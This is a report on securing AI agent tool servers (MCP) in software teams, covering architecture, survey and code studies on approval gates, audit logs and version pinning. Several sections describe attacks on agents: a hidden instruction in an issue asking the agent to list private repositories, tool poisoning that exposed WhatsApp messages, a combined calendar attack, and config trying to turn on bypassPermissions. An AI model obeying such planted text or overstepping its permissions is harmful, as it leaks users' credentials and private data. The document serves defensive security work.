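# Operational Security for AI Agent Tool Integrations in Software Teams

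## Agent tool servers and the security work they require

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Six government cyber security agencies published joint guidance on such systems in May 2026. TechInformed's report on the guidance describes them as language models working alongside external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. In a software team, the agent is usually a coding assistant. When a developer asks for a bug fix, the agent searches the code, edits files and runs the tests. It usually reaches other systems, such as the team's issue tracker or production database, through a tool server, a program that offers it functions to call.

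Most agents find and call tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), MCP had become the de facto standard by May 2026 and had spread faster than its security model developed. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the protocol leaves audit logging and approval largely to whoever builds or deploys the software. Kale argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the July 2026 revision made them responsible for still more. A team that connects a tool server therefore takes on security work.

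### The parts of the system

The host application is the program that runs the agent and connects it to tool servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop as examples. The host opens a separate connection to each server, keeps the conversation history and handles the user's consent. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes a design principle that a server should not see the whole conversation or the other servers, and the host has to enforce it.

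The separation does not extend to the model, which receives tool definitions from every connected server. When a host connects to a server, it requests a list of tools and receives a definition for each one. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description, a schema for the parameters and some optional fields, including annotations about how the tool behaves. Hosts must treat those annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The host pools the definitions from all its servers and gives them to the model, which relies on them to decide which tools to call and with which values. The model therefore reads one author's text while deciding how to use another author's tool. The list can also change after the user has approved the server, and the NSA notes that users often get no prompt to accept the change.

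Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, treat a tool server as a software dependency, much like a third-party library, but point out that the comparison is imperfect. A programmer writes the calls to a library, so the code shows which functions run and when. The model decides which of a server's tools to call, and when, while the application is running, so these calls can't be predicted by reading the application's source code.

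A local server runs on the developer's own machine, usually for a single host. A remote server runs on someone else's machines and typically serves many hosts over the network. GitHub offers its tool server in both forms. To run it locally, the developer supplies a personal access token, which works like a password. GitHub (2026) recommends keeping the token in an environment variable, but adds that some host applications, such as Windsurf, need it written directly into a configuration file. With the remote version, the developer can sign in through OAuth, a standard for delegated access. GitHub (2025) considers this safer because the credentials are short-lived and refresh automatically.

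A practical guide from GitHub also lists automatic upgrades as an advantage of the remote server. They help with patching, but they also mean that a server the team reviewed in March may behave differently in June without anyone on the team having changed it. In January, GitHub (2026) announced an intermediate option, in which a company runs one shared server that forwards each user's own OAuth token.

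Teams find servers through registries. The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and remained one in mid-2026. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that entries contain no code, only metadata pointing to a package or a network address. Each entry's name is tied to a verified GitHub account or internet domain. Code scanning is left to the package registries and to the marketplaces that build on the registry's data. The registry's maintainers remove malicious entries, and at launch Model Context Protocol (2025) invited the community to flag them. A listing is therefore decent evidence of who published a server but very little evidence of what the server does. Companies that want to list private servers have to host their own registry.

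### One request, from issue to code change

Suppose a developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub's tool server and asks it to fix issue 214 in a public repository. The developer also has access to several private repositories.

The exposure begins when the host connects to the server, before any work on the bug. Once the developer has signed in, the server acts with the developer's access to GitHub. When the model receives the tool definitions, the host could compare them with the ones the team approved and record the server's address and version.

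The model then selects a tool named `issue_read` and fills in the owner, the repository and the issue number. At this point it has read only the developer's request, the tool definitions and any standing instructions that the host loads. The host can hold the call at an approval gate until a person allows it. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call and should see the inputs before they leave the host, but a host can skip both and still speak the protocol correctly. Whether the person allows or denies the call, the host can log the tool, its parameters and the identity behind the call. If the call goes ahead, the server fetches the issue with the developer's token.

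When the issue text comes back, a model with access to the developer's credentials reads words that a stranger may have written. This step deserves the most suspicion, though it looks the most harmless. GitHub added two defences in December 2025 (GitHub, 2025). The server now strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks before the model sees them. In public repositories, an optional lockdown mode also withholds issues and comments from users who lack permission to push code. The NSA recommends storing a cryptographic hash of each result where feasible, which would let an investigator confirm later what the model received.

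To write the fix, the agent reads source files, edits them and runs the tests. It may do all this through functions built into the host, under the developer's account on the machine, without using a tool server. The model reads code, comments and test output, any of which may contain text from outside the team. GitHub's *Application card* describes how its command-line agent asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command. A team that logs only the traffic to its tool servers will miss actions taken through the host's built-in functions, and an unnoticed shell command can do more damage than most tool calls.

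Finally, the agent calls `create_pull_request`, which proposes merging the change into the main code. GitHub lists the same required OAuth scope, `repo`, for this tool and for `issue_read`. A token that allows the agent to read issues therefore also allows it to create pull requests, so separating reading from writing requires another control, such as the server's read-only mode or an approval gate. The gate could show the developer the pull request's title and target branch. Scanners can examine the new code, and a colleague can review it before the merge.

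When an agent opens a pull request with a developer's token, the record of who did the work is weaker because the pull request appears under the developer's name. GitHub's history alone may not show whether a person or an agent did the work. The US cyber security agency CISA (2026) lists such "accountability gaps" among the new risks of agentic systems.

GitHub's own cloud agent, which runs in a temporary environment away from the developer's machine, deals with the same request quite differently. According to GitHub's account of its safeguards:

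- Only people with write access can start the agent, and it never sees comments from anyone else.
- It can push to a single branch, and it cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either.
- Copilot appears as the author of each commit, with the requesting developer as co-author. The commits carry a signature, and their messages link to the session log.

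A team that assembles its own combination of host and servers gets few of these controls unless somebody sets them up.

### Prompt injection, tool poisoning and least privilege

Prompt injection happens when a model follows text in the data an agent reads as if it were an instruction from the user. GitHub's December announcement shows a code block that displays one harmless line of Python but also contains a hidden request to list the user's private repositories. The server's filter deletes the hidden line. This kind of filter only catches hidden text, so the same request written visibly in the body of an issue would pass through, because visible text is what the developer wants the agent to read.

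Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a warning about the protocol from the security company Invariant Labs. In a demonstration that the NSA recounts, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. The malicious server didn't need access to WhatsApp because the agent already had it. It also showed a benign description at installation and replaced it with the malicious one after the server's second use, so a careful review at installation would have found nothing wrong.

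Least privilege means giving a tool or agent only the access its task needs. An agent that reads files and pull requests needs two of the tools on GitHub's server, but loading the two groups they belong to would enable 27. Teams can name the individual tools they want instead, which also saves context. GitHub found that loading three to ten commonly used tools took up roughly 60 to 90 per cent less of the model's context than the default groups. A short tool list limits what the model can call, but a compromised server could still use everything its token permits, so the token's permissions have to be limited as well.

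Security work also has to cover combinations of servers. A March blog post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a local tool for running code. The calendar server did nothing unusual. Users routinely combine several servers in one session, and the post concludes that risk is a property of the whole session. An organisation that approves servers one at a time can end up with a dangerous combination, even if each server is acceptable on its own.

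### Review, monitoring and incident response

Three processes deal with these risks. In review, an organisation checks a tool server before letting anyone use it, and again when the server changes. The reviewer looks at who publishes the server, what its code and definitions contain and how much access it requests. The NSA advises organisations that already audit code to put MCP servers through their most stringent audit. The result holds only for the version reviewed, which is why pinning, or fixing a server to an exact version, is so important later.

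Once a server is in use, monitoring includes keeping an audit log of tool calls, sending alerts about unusual calls and searching for servers that nobody approved. The NSA suggests that organisations feed the logs into their existing security monitoring and regularly scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers.

Incident response begins when a team discovers that a server has been compromised or that an agent has done something harmful. The team has to disconnect the server, revoke the tokens it held and determine what it read or changed. The last step depends almost entirely on the logs collected during monitoring.

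Many teams do some of this informally, so it helps to define "mature" strictly. A mature process has an owner, is repeatable, leaves evidence and has been tested. A senior engineer who reads the source code of every new server is doing real security work, and may well catch more than a checklist would. But if the reading stops when the engineer goes on holiday, and nobody can later find out which version they read, the team does not have a mature review process. A written incident response plan is not mature until the team has tested it, for example by pretending that one server has been stealing tokens and timing how long it takes to revoke them all.

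A team's security maturity is separate from whether the servers it uses have vulnerabilities. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers, that let attackers run code through crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. Even a well-organised team could have been running the vulnerable version on the day of the disclosure, but it could have used its inventory to see who had the program and check that they upgraded, while a careless team would have had to ask around. A team with no process at all may also happen to use only sound servers, so scans that count flaws in published servers don't show how well the teams using them would cope.

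Agent skills, hooks and instruction files, like tool servers, help determine what an agent can run. Agent skills are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Hooks are code that runs at set points in a session, such as before or after a tool call. Instruction files contain standing guidance, such as a project's coding conventions. Many of these are ordinary files in the repository, so one commit can change how the agent behaves for everyone who works there. They need review and monitoring for the same reasons servers do, and a team that has to remove a malicious one needs to know who was using it.

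## What organisations report in surveys and interviews

Data on what teams do with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) come mostly from one set of interviews and one vendor's survey. Several larger surveys from 2026 cover AI agents, or AI in general, and help with some questions that the MCP studies left out. Claims that organisations handle tool servers badly are easy to find. For example, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) states that MCP security practices "remain inconsistent and lack maturity across organizations", but it takes this point from an earlier paper and has no survey data of its own.

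### Interviews with 20 practitioners

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, interviewed 20 people from eight companies. Eleven worked in the internet industry and nine in financial technology. The researchers chose participants for their knowledge of MCP. Each video interview lasted 90 to 120 minutes and followed a 31-question guide that the researchers had first refined with three other people. They later spoke to ten participants again, for half an hour each, to clarify vague answers.

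Ten of the 20 participants were software developers, the others were architects, business analysts and algorithm designers, and none had a security job title. The security questions covered whether participants had experienced data leaks or attacks, and which protective technologies they used.

Participants described fairly basic protection. Only 30 per cent of teams controlled permissions at the level of individual API functions. Most of the others only divided users into administrators and regular users, which falls well short of least privilege. Only 20 per cent of participants reported proactive defences, such as software that detects prompt injection. Chen and colleagues also call auditing and monitoring inadequate, but give no figure. One developer said the team relied on permission control and audit logs, and another said current protection could not effectively detect deliberate attacks.

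Sixteen participants said they lacked standard diagnostic tools for ordinary MCP faults, such as a server that stops responding. Diagnostic logs were often incomplete or unstructured, and even simple failures took a lot of manual work to trace. This matters for security too, because a team that can't work out why a call failed will probably struggle to work out what a compromised server read. One participant said that service usually recovered within ten minutes. That is a decent result for an outage, but restarting a server doesn't revoke a stolen token.

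The financial technology participants reported almost no risk from outside, because their companies avoid external APIs. This seems too confident, since an internal server can still pass text written by a customer to an agent.

Some of the percentages that Chen and colleagues report don't fit the groups they describe. They say 80 per cent of internet practitioners named prompt injection and agents overstepping their permissions as the core risks, but 80 per cent of 11 people is 8.8. Elsewhere they correctly give eight of the 11 as 72.72 per cent. The 80 per cent may be nine of the 11, rounded down from 82, or 16 of all 20 participants. They also refer to "30 per cent of teams", but 30 per cent of eight companies is 2.4. The figure would fit six of the 20 participants, some of whom may be colleagues describing the same controls. For diagnostic tools, they report 16 people in one place and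 100 per cent of participants in another.

These limits don't invalidate the study, but its figures are best read as "a few of the people interviewed" rather than as industry rates. The sample also leans towards people who know MCP well, some of whom have relevant open-source projects on GitHub. If their teams have coarse permissions and poor logs, less experienced teams probably do no better.

### A survey of 300 senior leaders

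Managers give a more positive account. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* surveyed 300 senior technical leaders in December 2025, with 100 each in software, financial services and retail. All held director-level posts or equivalent and had a large say in AI investment. Nearly 60 per cent worked at companies with more than 5,000 employees, and 78 per cent were in the United States.

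Stacklok asked which security measures "are applied to your organization's use of MCP servers". Among the software respondents, 67 per cent chose role-based permissions, and 60 per cent chose audit logging and monitoring. Another 54 per cent chose zero-trust access control, which checks every request, even those from inside the network, and 46 per cent chose network isolation.

The published list of answers has six named measures plus "other". None of the six covers reviewing a server before use, keeping an inventory, pinning versions or requiring approval for tool calls. So the best-known survey figures on MCP security don't cover review, which is arguably the most important control for a team that installs other people's servers.

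Stacklok also asked who "primarily manages security and compliance" for the MCP deployment. Among leaders in software companies, 37 per cent named the security team, 32 per cent the AI or data platform team and 23 per cent engineering. Only 3 per cent said responsibility was shared without a primary owner. Companies therefore disagree about which team should be the owner, and this may slow the work down.

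Many of these companies were still at an early stage with MCP. Of the software respondents, 26 per cent were planning or evaluating, 30 per cent were running a pilot, and 45 per cent were in limited or broad production. Since 60 per cent reported audit logging, at least a quarter of those who did had no tool server in production. A pilot can have good logs, but logging a handful of users is much easier than logging every developer's laptop.

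The respondents also had limited experience with MCP servers. Only 11 per cent were building or using them in production, while 39 per cent had a basic understanding but no hands-on experience. Those without hands-on experience would probably not know whether the logs record tool parameters.

Stacklok sells an MCP platform that it advertises as giving administrators full oversight, which is a reason for caution about these findings, though the direction of any bias isn't obvious. The finding that 64 per cent of software respondents see security as an obstacle to adoption helps to sell such a product, but the finding that most of them already have permissions and logging does little to help.

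### Inventories, approval and incident plans

The larger surveys cover controls that Stacklok didn't ask about. The best evidence on inventories is the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

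In that survey, 68 per cent had high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of all respondents were confident despite having found unknown agents. Forty-one per cent had made such discoveries several times, which weakens the charitable explanation that companies are confident, and find unknown agents, because they search properly. Only 21 per cent had a formal process for decommissioning agents, so a forgotten agent may still hold working credentials. The survey covered agents and not tool servers, but a company that doesn't know about an agent is unlikely to know what it connects to.

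Developers and auditors were the respondents in two other surveys with questions about human approval. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) covers 1,100 developers and other working professionals, who answered in late April. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, governance and security, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. The share who report human approval depends heavily on the wording:

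| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | They block agents from making unapproved system changes | 60% |
| ISACA | People approve most AI-generated actions before execution | 36% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A person is in the loop for most tasks | 24% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agents handle low-risk tasks alone, with human review of riskier actions | 53% |

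The 60 per cent and 24 per cent figures don't really conflict, because a developer can block unapproved changes to a system while letting the agent read files without asking. Either figure alone could mislead a reader about whether approval gates are the norm.

It's also unclear what respondents mean by blocking. They could mean a company rule, a setting they chose, or the permission prompt that came with their coding assistant, though *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports that 32 of 41 open-source hosts have no approval step for ordinary MCP calls by default. In the ISACA poll, 20 per cent did not know how people at their organisation oversee AI decisions.

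Incident response looks worse than approval. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39 per cent did not know whether a documented process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, 56 per cent did not know and 32 per cent thought they could do it within an hour.

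Despite this, 43 per cent were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. At least 31 per cent of respondents were therefore highly confident without reporting a tested shutdown process. These answers are compatible, because stopping a system and investigating it afterwards take different skills. But an organisation that has never rehearsed a shutdown has probably not rehearsed an investigation either.

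The ISACA respondents answered about AI systems in general, which might mean a chatbot on a website. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials, and Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential as oversight lags AI adoption* reports that ISACA paired European results from the poll with the launch of a new certificate. The European figures, from 681 people who answered in February 2026, are slightly worse than the global ones, with 59 per cent not knowing how quickly they could halt an AI system.

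The research company Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. About 31 per cent were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of those, 24 per cent had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38 per cent planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31 per cent had no plans to.

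The same survey found that 76 per cent of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 25 per cent of businesses overall. It also found that 48 per cent of large businesses formally reviewed the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 15 per cent overall. A company that installs a tool server takes on its publisher as a supplier of sorts, but most businesses have no existing supplier review procedure to extend to tool servers.

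### Why leaders' answers look better

The gap between Stacklok's 67 per cent for role-based permissions and Chen and colleagues' 30 per cent for fine-grained control may not reflect a disagreement between managers and staff. A system with one role for administrators and another for regular users has role-based permissions, so a leader could truthfully tick that box for the same arrangement that the interviewees described as crude.

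The choice of respondents also explains part of the gap. The leaders Stacklok surveyed mostly work at very large companies, which tend to have more of every control, as the UK figures show. Respondents' jobs also affect their answers. A director knows what the company has bought and what its policy requires, while a developer knows which servers are running on their own laptop. Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* reports that 60 per cent of organisations have agents in production and, unusually, cautions in a footnote that the figure may look high because the company deliberately sampled technical practitioners. By comparison, only 21 per cent of businesses in the UK survey had adopted any AI tools.

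Stack Overflow's breakdown by job title suggests that leaders are not simply complacent. In it, 62 per cent of senior executives agreed that security and privacy concerns were a barrier to using agents, compared with 46 per cent of full-stack developers, who work on both the visible and the server side of an application. The accompanying article, however, describes developers as the more worried group. Among the full-stack developers, 63 per cent disagreed that IT or information security policy was a barrier, which could equally mean that their companies have quick, well-run reviews or that nobody reviews anything.

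Survey figures on security practices may include plans. The DSIT and Home Office survey gave businesses a separate answer for practices they intended to introduce. In that survey, 24 per cent said they had any practices in place, and adding those who planned to introduce them would raise the figure to 62 per cent. Stacklok's security question is in the present tense and has no separate answer for plans. But several neighbouring questions explicitly mix current practice with plans, including one about where servers are or will be hosted, and the report describes the security measures as ones that respondents "were putting in place". A leader halfway through a pilot might reasonably have counted measures that were planned but not yet in place.

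"Audit logging" is the vaguest of these terms. One respondent might mean a full record of every tool call, while another might mean GitHub's pull request history or the cloud provider's record of API calls. Neither of the latter would necessarily show that an agent made the request, let alone which issue or document led it to do so. Stacklok's answer option also combines logging with monitoring, so a company that stores logs but never reads them could honestly choose it.

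Other surveys suggest that this is common. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 68 per cent of organisations cannot clearly tell agent activity from human activity, which was also the problem with the pull request in the GitHub example. Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Report*, which draws on more than 900 security leaders, finds that 82 per cent of organisations lack real-time visibility into how AI behaves. Miggo Security, which sells that kind of visibility, commissioned the work. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covers a survey in which 39 per cent reported only logging and after-the-fact monitoring as a control on sensitive agent actions. These findings are compatible with 60 per cent of software leaders having audit logs, but many of those logs would be of limited use to an investigator.

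Practitioners' accounts are biased too, because people who fix MCP faults all day have good reason to complain about diagnostic tools and may not know what the security team records centrally. In the Linux Foundation's *Greatest Obstacle for AI Adoption and Innovation is a Security Readiness Crisis* (2026), more than half of respondents report gaps in their capabilities for AI security, operations and monitoring. This partly supports the gloomier view, though an organisation may perceive a skills gap and still have the relevant controls in place.

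### The limits of self-report

Respondents can only report what they know about, which is a serious problem for figures on incidents. In the January survey for Token Security, 65 per cent had experienced an incident involving an AI agent in the past year. In a later Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the security company Zenity commissioned, the figure was 47 per cent. In a third survey, on financial services, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 20 per cent knew of AI security incidents and another 21 per cent were unsure whether they had had any.

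The same organisation ran all three surveys, so the spread from 20 to 65 per cent can't come from differences between research houses. The samples differ, and respondents may also differ in what they count as an incident. If an agent deletes the wrong branch, one office might count it while another treats it as routine. The 21 per cent who were unsure are probably the most informative group, because they at least know that their monitoring could have missed an incident.

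Reported incident rates are also a poor guide to which teams are safer, because organisations with better monitoring find more incidents. DSIT and the Home Office count only the breaches that businesses identified and were willing to report. In their survey, 69 per cent of large businesses reported breaches, compared with 42 per cent of micro businesses, and the government's analysts suggest that smaller organisations may be worse at spotting them. Similarly, a team that starts logging its tool calls will find problems it previously missed and report more incidents in its next survey.

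Even the person responsible for security may not know what their organisation does. Ipsos spoke to whoever was most responsible for cyber security at each business, and 18 per cent did not know whether their organisation adhered to any of three well-known security standards, all of which come with certificates. Respondents may know even less about tool servers, which usually have no certificate and which a developer can add in a minute by editing a configuration file.

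A questionnaire cannot establish some of the most important facts. A security lead can sincerely report that the company reviews its servers without knowing that one of them has changed since the review. A team that is confident it could investigate an attack can only establish that its logs would support an investigation by trying to reconstruct a real or simulated attack. None of these surveys gives the share of software teams that apply the most basic control, which is reviewing a tool server before they first use it, or again after it changes.

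## What public code shows about configuration and approval

Public code shows some of what surveys miss. Anyone can see whether a host application waits for approval before it calls a tool, or whether a configuration file names an exact version of a server. Three studies published between June and September 2026 examined such code at scale. Their evidence is firmer than a director's recollection, but a repository rarely shows who checked a server before adding it or what an agent later did with it.

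### Approval gates in host applications

Majeed and colleagues studied 1,723 open-source host applications. To find them, they ran 46 searches on GitHub, discarded repositories with fewer than ten stars, and used a language model to pick out the host applications from the remaining 6,994 candidates. They then read 50 of the applications to identify which controls existed, and used a second model to label the rest. Its labels matched the researchers' in 98.3 per cent of cases for those 50 applications and 96.5 per cent for another 30. The agreement is high, although the first figure comes from the same applications the researchers used to define the labels.

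Of these applications, 77.2 per cent let the user enable or disable servers or tools, but only 37.2 per cent have an approval gate. The user chooses which tools to enable in advance, and unless there is a gate, the model can then call any of them without further approval. The most common arrangement, found in 40.0 per cent of applications, has a list of enabled tools and some logging but no gate. Another 20.0 per cent have neither a list nor a gate, so the model can call any tool on any connected server.

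The code of two chat applications shows how approval of tool calls varies. ChatMCP opens a dialog box before a tool call, and the box stays open until the user allows or cancels the call. NextChat passes the model's request straight to the server and writes a line to its log.

The missing gates matter more as tools become more powerful. Majeed and colleagues cite a study of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that modify outside systems rose from 27 to 65 per cent of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

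The 37.2 per cent figure is probably too high as an estimate of how often calls wait for a person, because an application counts if its code contains a gate, even if the user can switch the gate off. The desktop application 5ire, for example, lets the user approve a tool once or permanently. In the study of 41 open-source hosts mentioned earlier, only 22 per cent had a gate for ordinary calls by default.

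The figure probably underestimates the share of everyday assistants that offer a gate, because about 22 per cent of the applications are tools for building or testing AI systems, and 10 per cent are infrastructure, such as proxies, which may have no user to ask. But even if every gate in the sample belonged to an assistant, only about 54 per cent of the assistants would have one. The study also counts each application once, so a hobby project with a dozen stars counts as much as a host with a huge user base. A gate only helps if the person reads the request, which nobody can check from the code.

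### Why most of these logs are not audit logs

In the study, 90.8 per cent of the applications do some logging, which looks like the best result, but the test is easy to pass. An application passes if it writes routine messages while it connects to a server, calls a tool or handles an error, so one that records a successful connection at start-up passes even if it never records a tool call.

An audit log has to record who or what called which tool, with which parameters, under which identity and with what result. In the shortened listing that Majeed and colleagues print, NextChat's log message contains only the connection's identifier.

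Suppose a stranger had planted an instruction in issue 214 that led the agent fixing it to read a private repository as well. From this kind of log, an investigator could tell only that the agent had called something on GitHub's server at a certain time. To reconstruct the attack, they would also need the name of the tool, the repository it read, the account whose token it used and the issue text the server returned.

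An audit log also has to be protected from alteration. Majeed and colleagues did not assess whether anyone could alter the logs, and an ordinary application log on a laptop is usually a file that the developer can edit. An agent that runs shell commands under the developer's account can probably edit it too. The 90.8 per cent figure is therefore only weak evidence that the 60 per cent of software leaders who told Stacklok they had audit logging and monitoring really had it.

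### Unpinned packages and broad grants

Whether a person sees a tool call depends on the host, but the configuration determines which program answers it. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined the configuration in 2,660 public repositories that each contain at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills, hooks or a list of tool servers. They call these repositories setups. Their scanner applied fixed rules to the files, and a second program checked its findings. A language model then judged the disputed cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

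Of the setups, 1,063 had MCP configuration, and 260 of those (24.5 per cent) contained at least one unpinned package. A typical case looks like this:

`npx -y @scope/server`

The command `npx` fetches a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and runs it. The option `-y` skips the installation prompt, and `@scope/server` stands for the package's name. The line doesn't specify a version, so if the publisher releases a new one, a machine that starts the server for the first time after that will normally run the new code. The file in the repository will stay the same, so reviewers will have no change to review. Writing `@scope/server@1.4.2` would pin the package to version 1.4.2.

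A machine that already has a copy of the package may keep using it. Two developers with identical configuration can therefore run different code, and after an incident nobody could tell from the repository's history which version each laptop ran.

Pinning the package doesn't pin its dependencies. That takes a lockfile, which records the exact version of each one. The other 75.5 per cent of setups with MCP configuration aren't necessarily pinned, because some may connect to a remote server by its web address and have no package version to pin.

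Kapner and colleagues also found permissions that approve a wide range of actions in advance. The settings of 67 setups, or 2.5 per cent of the total, contained broad execution grants such as `Bash(python:*)`, which approves Python commands without restricting which program they run. In 101 setups (3.8 per cent), skills approved tools too broadly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill's approval lasts only until the user's next message, so it is less serious than a permanent grant in the settings.

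In total, 409 setups (15.4 per cent) had an unpinned package or one of these two kinds of broad approval. Only 16 had both problems, judging from the published counts, so a team that has fixed one may still have the other.

### From a line in a file to its effect

Kapner and colleagues distinguish between the declaration, the meaning that a host's documentation gives it, and its effect in an actual deployment. For the `npx` line, the declaration is the text in the repository. Its documented meaning is that npm chooses the version and may use a copy already on the machine. Its effect depends on whether anyone opened the repository with an agent, whether the host loaded the file and which version npm chose that day. The study counted declarations and checked their meaning against documentation, but observed no deployments.

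An error in the study shows why the distinction is useful. The program `find` searches for files, but it can also run another command on each file it finds, so the scanner and the second program both classed any permission to use `find` freely as permission to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, such a permission does not cover the dangerous forms of the command. When the researchers noticed this, they had to remove 62 findings on which the two programs had agreed.

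The effect of a configuration line can also depend on the host's version. Since version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, a project's own settings can no longer turn on `bypassPermissions` mode, so a committed file that tries to do so may be dangerous only on older installations.

Scanning files has so far been little help in finding dangerous combinations of components. Kapner and colleagues tried a rule that flags repositories where one component could read a credential and another could send it over the network. All six repositories it flagged were false positives. Five used a key with the service that had issued it, as intended. In the sixth, the scanner misclassified code that counts tokens, the units of text a model processes, as access to a credential.

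The counts are fairly solid. The researcher's verdicts matched the language model's in only 70.7 per cent of the disputed cases, but there were few disputes. Across all six categories in the study, which include some formatting faults, the share of affected setups is 17.8 per cent without the disputed findings and 18.3 per cent with all of them. Nobody checked a sample of the files the scanner passed, so what it missed is unknown.

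The sample is a bigger concern. Kapner and colleagues found repositories through GitHub topics, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which favour people who advertise their agent tooling. They also dropped repositories that contained only instruction files. About 40 per cent of their setups have MCP configuration. For *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) started from 36,710 established software projects on GitHub. They found agent configuration in 4,738 projects, of which only 124 (2.6 per cent) had MCP configuration.

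The second sample is also biased, because it excludes projects less than 18 months old. Still, the 24.5 per cent figure clearly applies to enthusiasts who publish their configuration. They may be more careful than ordinary developers because others will copy their work, or less careful because they try out many servers.

### Copied and rarely revised files

Configuration can also go wrong through neglect. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, looked for signs of neglect in 10,008 public repositories. The study is part of a proposal for Madatha's own product for managing agent configuration, so the author has an interest in finding it badly managed, but Madatha openly identifies the weak results.

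Only 846 of the repositories contained agent configuration files, 6,145 in total. These include `CLAUDE.md` (the instruction file for Claude Code), everything in the `.claude` folder, and the equivalent instructions for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. For comparison, Madatha also collected the repositories' GitHub Actions workflow files, which define automated jobs such as tests.

| | Agent configuration files | GitHub Actions workflow files |
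|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 6,145 | 24,436 |
| Files with a single commit | 58% | 14% |
| Median age | 4 months | 17 months |
| Median commits per month | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Files that declare permissions | 0.5% | 33% |

Madatha's main finding is that 10.1 per cent of configuration paths are exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. This copying is a risk because correcting a bad instruction in a popular file does not correct the copies, and no list exists of where they are.

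The 10.1 per cent is 3,075 files out of about 30,581, a total that combines agent files and workflow files, although Madatha presents it as a rate for agent files alone. Four-fifths of that total are workflow files, which may account for most of the copying. Based on the published totals, the share of agent files that are copies could be anywhere from zero to about half.

The single-commit count is accurate, but it is weak evidence of neglect because most of the agent files were only a few months old. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) reports a median of 82 days between updates to a workflow file, so a four-month-old file revised at the same pace would have changed about once.

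Madatha adjusts for age by dividing each file's commits by its age in months, which narrows the gap to 0.4 versus 0.6 commits per month. The count includes the commit that created the file, which raises the rate most for young files, so the real difference in revisions may be somewhat larger.

*Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that 67.0 per cent of Claude Code's instruction files had changed in more than one commit, whereas 59 per cent of the Claude files in Madatha's sample had only one commit. The two studies probably counted different things. Madatha's Claude files include everything in the `.claude` folder, such as skills and saved commands, and there are more than six for each repository with any agent configuration. People may well revise their main instruction file regularly but leave a saved command alone while it works.

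Neither figure shows whether anyone reviewed the files, because a file's commit count doesn't indicate how much review it had. Authorship is slightly more informative. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that the main author of a `CLAUDE.md` file makes 91 per cent of its changes on average. The average is 96 per cent for `AGENTS.md`, a similar file that several hosts read. Files that have changed only once raise these averages, because one person made their only change. Even so, it seems common for one person to maintain the instructions for everybody's agent.

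### Permissions in prose and in settings

The largest gap in Madatha's comparison is in permissions, which 0.5 per cent of agent files declare, compared with 33 per cent of workflow files. This result is not robust.

The finding, which Madatha calls indicative, rests on only 31 files. Madatha's program found 37 matches, of which six were false, though elsewhere the paper gives the false matches as six out of 19. Madatha did not systematically check for declarations that the program had missed, and a few dozen of those would double the rate.

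A more basic problem is that the two groups contain different kinds of file. Developers are supposed to set an automated job's permissions in a workflow file, but most agent configuration is prose. In the dataset that Galster and colleagues compiled, 9,470 of 15,591 configuration items are instruction files and only 472 are settings files. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) lists where each host keeps each kind of configuration. Claude Code's project settings are in `.claude/settings.json`, not in `CLAUDE.md`, and its tool servers are configured in `.mcp.json`, a file that Madatha did not collect. It is therefore normal for a `CLAUDE.md` file to contain no permission declaration.

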